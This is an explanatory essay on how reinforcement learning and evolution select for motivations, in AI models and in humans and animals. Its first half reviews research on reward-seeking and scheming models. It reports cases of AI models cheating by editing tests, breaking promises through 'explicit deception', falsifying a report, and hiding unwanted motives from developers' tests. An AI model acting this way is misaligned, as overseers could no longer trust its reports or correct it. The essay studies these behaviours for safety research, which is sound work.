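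The close match mainly shows that sampling can estimate the covariance accurately. The model's behaviour is more surprising. With four options, following a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. Following one that is right half the time is an improvement, but the model still gets half the questions wrong and would have earned more reward by doing the arithmetic. Presumably following the hint was an easy improvement on what the model could already do, and it became common before anything better did. Hint-following is also a less pure case of hitchhiking than the foxes' ears, because it helped produce the correct answers.

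In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally grew weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A trait's early correlation with reward therefore gives some indication of whether it will strengthen or weaken, but not by how much.

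One example is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem without them. The nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. The habit also spread to other personalities, where nobody had applied the reward. OpenAI's explanation is that later training can reuse a model's earlier outputs and carry over the habits in them.

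### Motivations that cause their own selection

The motive behind an AI's answer usually can't be inferred from the answer. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) instead ask what behaviour each motive would cause and whether training would then strengthen that motive. They use "motivation" for anything that makes an AI more likely to take actions it expects to lead to some result *X*. This definition is a way to predict behaviour, like the descriptive sense of a value function, and it doesn't assume that the network has a separate part for wanting *X*.

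In the behavioural selection model, a motivation gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that motivation. Often it is enough for the motivation to aim at a result that goes along with being strengthened. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where its rewards appear. If it can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it can't, its best option may be to pass the tests it is meant to pass, which raises both the logged number and the training reward, and so strengthens the motivation. How much influence a motivation gains can therefore depend on what the AI is able to do.

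Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward in a simple training setup.

| What drives the AI | Why it scores well | How it could lose influence | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It aims at the reward itself | It takes a reward that developers offer for bad behaviour as a test | Keeps doing whatever seems to be rewarded |
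| Scheming | It needs to get through training to gain power later | It tries to escape or sabotage work, or mistakes a test for a real opportunity | Seeks long-term power |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Each drive earns reward in its own kind of task | It meets a kind of task that none of the drives fit | Depends on the drives, and may closely resemble training |

Narrow drives can be rules like "close every bracket you open" or habits like cheating on a particular kind of test, which aren't goals in the ordinary sense. A system might also care about reward in coding tasks but about the user's interests in conversation.

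The motivation that developers intend is missing from the table because it earns the maximum reward only if the reward is perfect. If an automatic test for a program is wrong, an AI that writes the program the user wanted will score lower than one that satisfies the faulty test. Developers can fix the test, or they can change the instructions during training so that the user asks the AI to satisfy the test. The second method, called inoculation prompting, makes an AI that is motivated to follow instructions more likely to keep that motivation.

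Another discussion, *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, includes the argument that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. One reply points out that a reward can also depend on how the outcome is achieved, for instance by scoring the whole chain of reasoning against a set of principles. That seems right, though a grader would then have to judge reasoning, and a model could learn to write reasoning that the grader rates highly.

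Reward doesn't favour one motivation over another when they are equally fit. Mallen and Shlegeris call the other factors that might do so "implicit priors". Unlike an observer's prior, these are facts about the learning process. One is pretraining, since a model tends to stay close to the human text it learned from unless RL moves it away. Simplicity might favour reward-seeking or scheming over a long list of separate drives. The number of possible long-term goals is a reason to expect scheming, subject to the objections to such counting arguments. A bias towards speed works against scheming, because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer might also lose its original goal during long training and become a reward-seeker.

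The model doesn't assign weights to these priors, so it doesn't produce a probability for any motivation, but it does help show when priors matter. Suppose narrow drives start out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each update raises the odds of reward-seeking by 1%. Reward-seeking would become equally common after about 694 updates. A small difference in fitness can therefore outweigh a large prior if training lasts long enough and includes situations where the difference shows. If the two are equally fit, training doesn't change the odds.

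Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to continue until only the fittest motivations remain. Many current models probably never try some ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, so they finish RL without adopting them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the outcome depends heavily on the model's state before RL begins.

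Developers also select among models by testing a trained model and, if they dislike the result, sometimes changing the training and trying again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, describes tracking signs of misalignment across the steps of RL and using them to decide whether to continue. This selection makes simple reward-seeking less likely to survive. Developers can offer a high reward for something harmful, and a reward-seeker will accept even if it knows that they will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that cares about keeping its influence would refuse the offer and avoid detection, so testing can remove one unintended motivation and leave another that is harder to find.

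### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model that trains on only one task can learn what works in that task, or even memorise the right answers, without thinking about reward. But if it trains on thousands of different tasks, a strategy that works in all of them, such as thinking about reward, might have an advantage. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, turns this idea into a toy model.

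The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. Any other attempt relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in that task. If *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *r* its average reward and *l* the average reward from local skill, the expected reward is

$$R=p\,r+(1-p)\,l$$

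Training adjusts *p* to increase *R*. The effect on *R* of a small change in the log-odds of *p* is

$$p(1-p)(r-l)$$

which has the same form as the covariance in the Price equation. Reward-seeking grows while it earns more than local skill, but only slowly when it is rare. Both *r* and *l* also improve with practice. If nearly all attempts use local skill, local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has become common.

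Training in more environments can change this result, because every environment can reinforce reward-seeking, while each local skill is reinforced only in its own environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each environment triples the odds of reward-seeking before its local skill catches up. A model that begins with odds of 1 to 1,000 ends at 3 to 1,000 after training in one environment. If the tendency transfers fully and the model trains in ten environments, the odds rise by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, to about 59 to 1.

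In the toy model, the effect of each environment also depends on how common reward-seeking already is. If reward-seeking starts out rarer, it takes over only after more environments. A log-log plot of the number of environments needed against the starting probability is roughly a straight line. The pattern was similar in simulations where the environments differed from one another.

The conclusion relies on several assumptions:

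- Reward-seeking earns more than local skill on average at the start.
- Reward-seeking transfers between environments at least as well as local skill does.
- Practice at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model do that task when it does think about reward.
- Transfer from different environments simply adds up.
- Both kinds of attempt can eventually reach the same maximum reward, and thinking about reward costs nothing.

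The post calls several of these unrealistic. One commenter noted that it also leaves out the added difficulty of learning to reason about reward, which may not be worthwhile if reward-seeking still needs the local skill in every task. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic generalises across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Task variety might therefore favour general competence, or a general wish to do what the user asks, just as much. The equations would be the same for any other strategy that transfers well.

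*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and co-authors, Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The researchers checked the framework on several RL setups.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

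We can tell reward-seeking from doing what developers intend only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend. Describing such a conflict in the request works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test and act as it thinks the testers would like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used training to change the model's beliefs instead.

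For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals, that presented it as fact. One copy of a model trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, and never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

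$$R(\text{grader for, users against})-R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

where *R* is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the method used documents about only one party's wishes, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them. Using documents that put two parties' wishes in direct conflict mostly solved this problem. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, the method usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

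They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents, which should have affected every conflict.

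The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds it can't finish its work without breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leaders want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
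|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In one case the researchers picked out, the late checkpoint described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The effect also appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model mostly honest, even though its leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. This is good evidence that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards. A developer who saw only the honest version would have had no reason to worry.

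Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short coding tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than editing tests.

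These measurements don't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, because both would change their behaviour if their beliefs about the grader changed. The o3 result also comes from a single run, though Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from another company's model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily cheated tasks differently from others, increasingly so as training went on. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

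### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers publish checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. The effect did not replicate. This was a course project, but vigji released the code, the documents and all the test outputs, so others can check it.

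The two studies addressed the same question, but their models were trained quite differently. The o3 checkpoints came from different points in a large company's training run, which included no safety training. Olmo went through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers before RLVR, and it probably had much less RL than o3. If reward-seeking builds up slowly or needs very varied tasks, as the toy model implies, Olmo may not have had enough RL or enough task variety to develop it.

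The test itself may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup. Even in their own experiments, models could often state a new belief when asked but didn't always use it in a task. Researchers could check the method on Olmo by training a model to please its grader and seeing whether the method detects that motivation.

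Longer RL does seem to make models in the same family more likely to mention that they might be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR, and the version with more training did this roughly twice as often. A model has to notice a grader before it can act on what the grader rewards, though it can notice a test without caring about the result. The Olmo null result is therefore a good reason to doubt that every RL run produces reward-seeking, but only a weak reason to doubt the o3 measurements.

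TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models had double-digit rates. Developers can evidently make cheating rare. But a reward-seeker that expects graders to punish cheating would also avoid it, so a low rate doesn't show why a model behaves well. To find out, we would need to change the model's beliefs about the grader.

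### How far a rewarded trait spreads

Good behaviour can spread beyond the tasks where training rewards it. OpenAI researchers supplemented a model's normal RL with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, concern for people's well-being and willingness to accept correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, flattery, cheating and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without any health or science data improved results on health.

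The improvements were also fairly robust. Hostile prompts that badly disrupted the baseline model had much less effect on this one, and harmful fine-tuning weakened the trained traits less. The model remained just as easy to steer with helpful instructions.

This is encouraging evidence that one general tendency can be easier to learn than many separate ones, as when training on insecure code produced broad misalignment. But the 44 improvements aren't independent confirmations, because many of the benchmarks measure similar things. A model could also do better on most of them by learning that graders reward honesty and concern for others. The resistance to harmful fine-tuning makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this explanation directly, using documents in which the grader rewards something else.

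Bad behaviour sometimes stays close to the situations in which training rewarded it. In the "Hacker Opus" study, Qi and co-authors found that misconduct stayed mostly within graded tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a similar model at Anthropic that cheated in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. But Højmark and colleagues cite work in which training on cheating increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts.

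We would expect a reward-seeking model to misbehave only in graded tasks, because it has nothing to gain from cheating where there is no grader. We would expect the same pattern from a model with a narrow habit of cheating that only certain kinds of task trigger. Researchers could distinguish the two with a task that looks just like the graded ones but that the model believes nobody will score. The model should still cheat there if it is acting from habit, but not if it is seeking reward.

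## How evolution and experience shape what people value

People also learn from rewards, but no developer chose what rewards them. Two learning processes shape their values. Evolution made people find sugar rewarding and burns painful, and over a lifetime they learn more specific values, such as a love of jazz, that build on those reactions.

The simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) includes both evolution and learning within a lifetime. Each agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function and spends its life learning to collect as much of that reward as it can. Agents have children and die of hunger or old age, so reward functions that lead agents to food should tend to spread.

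### Rewards that differ from fitness

Because evolution selects for fitness, we might expect it to produce animals that find fitness itself rewarding. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested a version of this idea by giving simulated animals thousands of reward functions and measuring how well each did.

The animals lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An animal gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The locations of food and water varied between lifetimes, so each animal had to learn the route for itself.

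Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these functions led to higher fitness than any based on hunger alone. The table shows the best one.

| State of the animal | Fitness gained per step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

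The first two states contribute equally to fitness, but the best reward function gives the thirsty one a slightly lower reward. The researchers ignored the odd difference between the last two rows because the animals were so rarely full. Every reward function that beat the hunger-based ones penalized thirst, and the best penalty was about 0.04. When staying free of thirst was too rewarding, the animals didn't eat often enough.

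In a second experiment, food appeared in two boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant than ordinary hunger, so animals practised opening boxes long before there was food in them and were ready when it arrived. In a real animal, we would call this behaviour curiosity or play.

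The best reward differs from fitness because these animals are limited learners that rely on trial and error. A separate dislike of thirst gives them an earlier signal to learn from, which they wouldn't need if they could work out from the start that they must drink in order to eat. This makes it less surprising that people want food, sex and company and mostly don't care about the frequency of their alleles. But the researchers chose which states a reward could depend on and then searched every combination, so the experiment shows what selection can favour, not which rewards humans evolved.

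### Sweet water and toy snakes

Evolution can also affect which new likes and fears an animal picks up easily. Early theories of conditioning assumed that any cue could come to signal any outcome equally well, which *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* calls the equipotentiality principle.

The psychologist John Garcia came across evidence against it while studying low doses of radiation. Irradiated rats drank less, but only in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles instead of the glass ones in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the rats were avoiding the taste of the water from the plastic bottles (Domjan, 2015, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*).

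*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) reports an experiment in which rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some rats were then made ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, and others got an electric shock to the feet. Afterwards, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

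The training was ambiguous because the sick rats had always met the taste and the noise together. Their experience fitted "sweet water makes me ill" and "noisy water makes me ill" equally well, and the rats' own bias determined which one they learned. Tastes being easier to notice can't explain this, because the result reversed when shock replaced illness.

The original experiment had no control groups, which Domjan considers a serious shortcoming. Domjan and Van Miller later found that a recent shock makes rats wary of unfamiliar lights and noises for a few minutes, and that illness makes them wary of new tastes, even if nothing links the cue to the punishment. To rule out this general wariness as the explanation, they paired the cue with a punishment only once and gave every conditioned rat both punishments on different days, only one of which followed the cue. Rats still avoided a light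 paired with shock and a taste paired with illness, but showed no sign of learning to avoid a light paired with illness or a taste paired with shock.

Adult rats might have learned from months of meals that food causes stomach trouble. To test this, Domjan's laboratory repeated the experiment with newborn pups, using a smooth cardboard surface instead of the light because pups can't yet see or hear. The same pattern appeared in pups one and five days old, which makes a strong genetic basis very plausible. But the evidence comes from fewer than a dozen studies with the full design, among some three thousand reports on taste aversion, which is odd for such a famous result.

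Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, found a similar bias in what monkeys learn from each other. They studied 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. The researchers filmed two other monkeys reacting in terror to snakes, then edited the tapes so that the same terror seemed to be a response to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Each of the 22 monkeys watched one version over 12 sessions.

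To test for fear, the researchers put a toy snake or flowers in an open box with a treat on a ledge behind it, and timed how long the monkey took to reach across. Before watching the tapes, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer over the snake and showed more signs of distress, while the others reached over the flowers as readily as before. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same result for a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In earlier work, the monkeys had learned about as fast when flowers signalled food as when snakes did, so they were able to learn about flowers.

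These monkeys did not fear snakes at first, but they were predisposed to learn to, so their fear depended on both evolution and what they happened to see. There is a good case that natural selection produced this predisposition for snakes, since India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has many venomous ones. But Cook and Mineka admit there is little evidence that crocodiles preyed on these monkeys, and the fear of crocodiles might just be a fear of snakes that spread to a similar shape.

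### How strong the readiness is

Ohman and Mineka (2001) later extended this idea in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*. They proposed that people have an evolved fear module, a dedicated brain circuit that responds automatically to threats our ancestors faced and is hard to override by thinking.

The evidence for this is weaker in humans than in monkeys. In many studies, researchers paired pictures with shocks, then stopped the shocks to see whether learned reactions to snakes and spiders faded more slowly than reactions to neutral pictures. Åhs and colleagues (2018) reviewed 27 such tests, found a statistically significant result in only 10, and concluded that the effect replicates poorly.

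Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting successful studies is misleading when the studies are too small to detect a real effect. Del Giudice's reanalysis tentatively supports the effect but estimates that it is small, accounting for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in responses, or 1.2% without the studies from Arne Öhman's group. Reliably detecting the smaller effect would take between 100 and 230 participants, but the median study had 54. An effect this small probably can't explain phobias.

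All of this evidence concerns how slowly a fear fades in people, whereas Cook and Mineka measured whether monkeys acquired one at all. A small effect on how slowly fear fades is compatible with a large effect on whether it is acquired. People have also heard stories about snakes all their lives. *Preparedness and phobias* (Davey, 2010) discusses the possibility that they expect bad things to follow from such animals, without any specific evolved link. That could explain many of the human results, but monkeys that had never encountered a snake would have had no obvious source for the expectation.

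*Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (2020) presents the view that people learn to fear snakes by the same general mechanism as they learn to fear anything else, and that evolution mainly affects what catches their attention. Whether evolution shapes attention or fear itself may not matter much for how likely people are to end up fearing snakes, because a learner that notices snakes more readily has more chances to learn about them. Similarly, the video-game agents that kept coming across keys learned to value keys.

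### Rules against doing and rules against allowing

Most people's moral rules forbid causing a bad outcome but not letting it happen. A child who learns not to drop litter doesn't usually conclude that walking past someone else's litter is just as bad. Philosophers and psychologists call such rules act-based, and contrast them with consequence-based rules, which would also forbid letting the outcome happen.

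Children rarely hear anyone explain the distinction, and a scolding for dropping litter fits both rules. Some researchers therefore attribute the distinction to emotions, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that ordinary statistical learning could be enough to explain it.

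They rely on the size principle, which researchers also use to explain how children learn words. If examples come at random from the things a rule forbids, then a narrow rule predicts each example more strongly than a broad one does, because it spreads its probability over fewer cases. After *n* examples that fit both rules,

$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}{P(D\mid\text{broad})}=\left(\frac{\text{size of broad rule}}{\text{size of narrow rule}}\right)^n$$

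Suppose the act-based rule prohibits five ways of dropping litter, and the consequence-based rule prohibits those five plus five ways of leaving litter where it lies. Each scolding for dropping litter then favours the act-based rule by 2 to 1, and five scoldings favour it by 32 to 1, because if leaving litter were also wrong, someone would probably have been scolded for it by now.

A child can use the size principle only if the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If parents scold people for dropping litter because dropping is easier to notice, the ratio goes back to 1. The robot in the red-ball room met only red balls because of what was in the room, not because of the reward rule, so further examples never helped.

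The size principle also works slowly, yet Nichols's team found that adults inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone breaking it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn this bias from other rules rather than being born with it. Someone who has taken marbles from several bags, and found that each bag held only one colour, will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this general expectation an overhypothesis. If most of the rules we learn are act-based, we should likewise come to expect the next one to be act-based.

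Ayars and Nichols taught people made-up rules to test whether the rules they had already learned affected how they interpreted a new one. Participants who had first learned three consequence-based rules were more likely than those who had learned three act-based rules to think that a new rule forbade allowing an outcome as well as causing it. The effect was stronger after three consequence-based rules than after one. In the last study, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to interpret a new rule as covering accidents.

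So the bias is quite easy to shift, as we would expect if people had learned it. But an innate bias that people can revise in response to evidence would shift too, and these participants had lived with act-based rules for years whichever account is right. If the bias is learned, we also need to explain why most rules are act-based. Perhaps such rules are easier to enforce, or perhaps the people who made them shared an innate bias, in which case the explanation still relies on one. A learner must also be able to tell doing from allowing before it can prefer the narrow rule. I think the experiments show that people could come to favor act-based rules without an innate bias towards them, but they don't make such a bias unlikely.

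### Money, plastic discs and chilli

The strongest case for contingency comes from work on how new rewards form. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) separates innate incentives, such as food and pain, from acquired ones, which start out neutral and come to be valued for their own sake.

In conditioned reinforcement, a neutral cue becomes rewarding because a reward keeps following it. A common model of this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

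$$V(t+1)=V(t)+\alpha\,[R(t)-V(t)]$$

Here *V* is the value of the cue, *R* is the reward that follows it, and α sets the speed of learning. If the reward is worth 10 and α is 0.2, a cue that starts at zero is worth 2 after one pairing, 3.6 after two and about 8.9 after ten. Two people with the same innate rewards will therefore value different things if different cues preceded those rewards.

*V* is a prediction of reward, but an animal can come to value the cue in itself, not only as a means to the reward. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats sick. The rats no longer had any reason to want the sugar water, but they still pressed a lever to see the cue.

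Values further from the original reward may depend on it even less. In another experiment, animals learned that a light preceded food and then that a tone preceded the light. After the researchers made the food unappealing, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. This experiment measured reflexes such as salivation rather than choices, so it is weaker evidence about what the animals wanted.

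Rigoli also thinks that people can come to want something by watching others pursue it. The best evidence is a study of children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for a correct answer didn't improve their performance. It did after they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves. But the children may have wanted to be treated like the others, which could be an innate social want newly directed at the discs.

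Experience can even reverse an innate aversion. Babies dislike bitter tastes, but many adults love coffee, and someone who still enjoys it after switching to decaf is a little like Parkinson's rats. Chilli causes pain, yet the psychologist Paul Rozin studied a Mexican village where children came to like it as they grew up. The pigs and dogs that ate the same spicy scraps did not, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't explain the change. Rigoli expects experience to alter the strength of innate incentives, sometimes dramatically, but rarely to erase them, and chilli seems to be an exception.

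Moral ideals are much more abstract than plastic discs. Rigoli speculates that a person who has learned to enjoy religious services, traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer that they value respecting tradition, and then pursue that in new situations. Nobody has tested this. Whatever the mechanism, people seem to form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them, so chance events early in life could have lasting effects on what they value.

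### Shard theory and social drives

Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, both critics of counting arguments, proposed in 2022 that evolution had to specify rather little for people to end up caring about each other. Their shard theory assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is mostly unstructured at birth, and that the brain learns by predicting sensory input and by reinforcement from simple built-in rewards.

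Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink, such as reaching for juice when it is in view. As the child learns more about the world, this tendency grows into a disposition to make plans that lead to juice. They call such a disposition a shard. Adults have many shards, which become active in different situations and compete or cooperate to determine what the person does. The child ends up wanting juice rather than the reward signal, just as Turner's mouse ended up heading for a corner.

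Turner argues that genetically specified rewards are simple because the genome can't refer to ideas a person hasn't learned yet. Each brain forms its own concept of honesty, in a pattern of connections that genes can't specify in advance, so evolution can't have attached a reward to it directly. Evolution could attach a reward to sugar, because taste receptors are in the same place in everyone.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, agrees that most of the brain learns from scratch and that reinforcement is central. But he thinks older regions, especially the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain many specific innate drives, including social ones behind compassion, spite and the desire to be liked or admired.

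Byrnes also proposes a solution to the problem about concepts. An innate circuit can detect something crude, such as a face or a human voice. A learned part of the brain can learn to predict when that detector will fire, and will eventually respond when the person merely thinks about somebody. If innate circuits can read that prediction, evolution can make thoughts about other people rewarding even though the genome doesn't specify where the brain stores them. This shows that the genome is less restricted than Turner suggests, but not that the brain works this way.

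The disagreement is partly one of degree, since shard theory can allow a built-in reward for, say, seeing a smile. It is also hard to test. Byrnes would expect a child to keep seeking approval after it stopped bringing treats or hugs, but so would Pope and Turner, because Parkinson's rats show that a want can outlive the reward that produced it. Young children in every culture studied try to bond and cooperate with adults, but this does not help much to settle the disagreement. Nearly all of them depend on adults for food and warmth, so the same simple rewards could teach all of them to care about people.

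Better evidence would come from cases where simple rewards and social wants lead to different behavior. In the 1950s, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, and the monkeys clung to the one covered in soft cloth even when only the bare wire one gave milk, so their attachment didn't come from food. But the feel of soft cloth is itself a simple reward, which Pope and Turner could easily add to their list.

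A genetic or brain difference that removed compassion but left learning, fear, pain and the enjoyment of touch intact would favour Byrnes's view, particularly if it had this effect in people with ordinary upbringings. Byrnes cites twin and adoption studies finding that growing up in the same home does little to make adults' personalities alike. This is evidence against the idea that parents determine their children's values through rewards. It is weaker evidence against shard theory, because friends and the wider culture also shape people's experience, and genes could affect personality by making simple rewards stronger or weaker.

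Researchers could also study the question with simulated learners, as Singh and colleagues did. They could raise many agents among caregivers and companions, giving some agents rewards only for things like food, warmth and touch, and giving others specific social drives as well. If the first group reliably learned to help companions who could do nothing for them in return, and kept doing so in unfamiliar situations, evolution wouldn't have needed to build in much more than those basic rewards. If only the second group did, or if the first group's concern for others appeared in only some runs, Byrnes's account would be considerably more plausible.

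## How alike the values of separate learners turn out

Billions of people and dozens of language models have already formed values. We can cautiously treat them as repeated runs of a learning process, since we can't rerun humanity's development to see which values recur. If the process makes some values more likely than others, separate learners should agree more often than they would by chance.

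Suppose a process produces value *i* with probability $p_i$, and two learners go through it independently. If there are *n* candidate values, the two end up with the same one with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2=\frac{1}{n}+\sum_i\left(p_i-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

When all candidates are equally likely, the last term is zero and the learners agree with probability 1/*n*. Any bias makes agreement more likely. With four candidates, two learners agree 25% of the time if the process is unbiased, and 52% of the time if one candidate has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each.

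The 25% figure for chance agreement is based on four candidates. When we split the red-ball robot's "being rewarded" into three separate goals, the list grew to six, which would lower chance agreement to about 17%. Whether learners agree "more than chance" therefore depends on the baseline researchers choose.

The formula also assumes that the learners are independent. Suppose a single event decided, with even odds, whether all of a population's descendants would prize piety. A million descendants now agree, but the probability that they would prize piety was only 1/2, and their values provide no more information about the process than one coin toss. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. Societies can agree because of common ancestry, trade, conquest or schoolbooks, and language models can agree because of shared training text.

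### Ten values in 63 nations

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for agreement between nations on values. People rated more than 50 values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers grouped the values into ten types, averaged the ratings within each nation, and correlated each nation's averages with those of all the other nations in the same set of samples.

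| Who answered | Nations | Average correlation with the other nations |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, in representative or nearly representative samples | 13 | 0.92 |
| School teachers | 56 | 0.90 |
| College students | 54 | 0.91 |

Benevolence (helping and being loyal to people one is close to) came first in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) came next, and power always came last. This agreement is far closer than chance would produce. If nations ordered the ten values at random, fewer than one pair in a thousand would have rankings that correlated at 0.9 or more.

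But that baseline is easy to exceed, because the researchers took the items from earlier surveys, religious texts and the research literature, so the list leaves out anything that people don't commonly call a value. The choice of items also affects the scores somewhat. When Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each type of value into two halves, the importance scores from the two versions of the survey had an average correlation of 0.82.

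The main exceptions came from Africa. In every sample of black African teachers or students, people rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. African students' averages correlated with the worldwide ones at only 0.73. Students in Fiji and the Philippines ranked the values similarly. Some of the African and Fijian data were unreliable, but the more reliable African samples showed the same ranking.

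Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation with others in its region to see whether neighbours had copied each other. Outside Africa, nations resembled their neighbours only about 0.01 more than they resembled the world as a whole. This is decent evidence against local copying as the main cause of the agreement, but it can't rule out influences that reached nearly everyone, such as a common origin or modern schooling, which teachers and students have had more of than most people.

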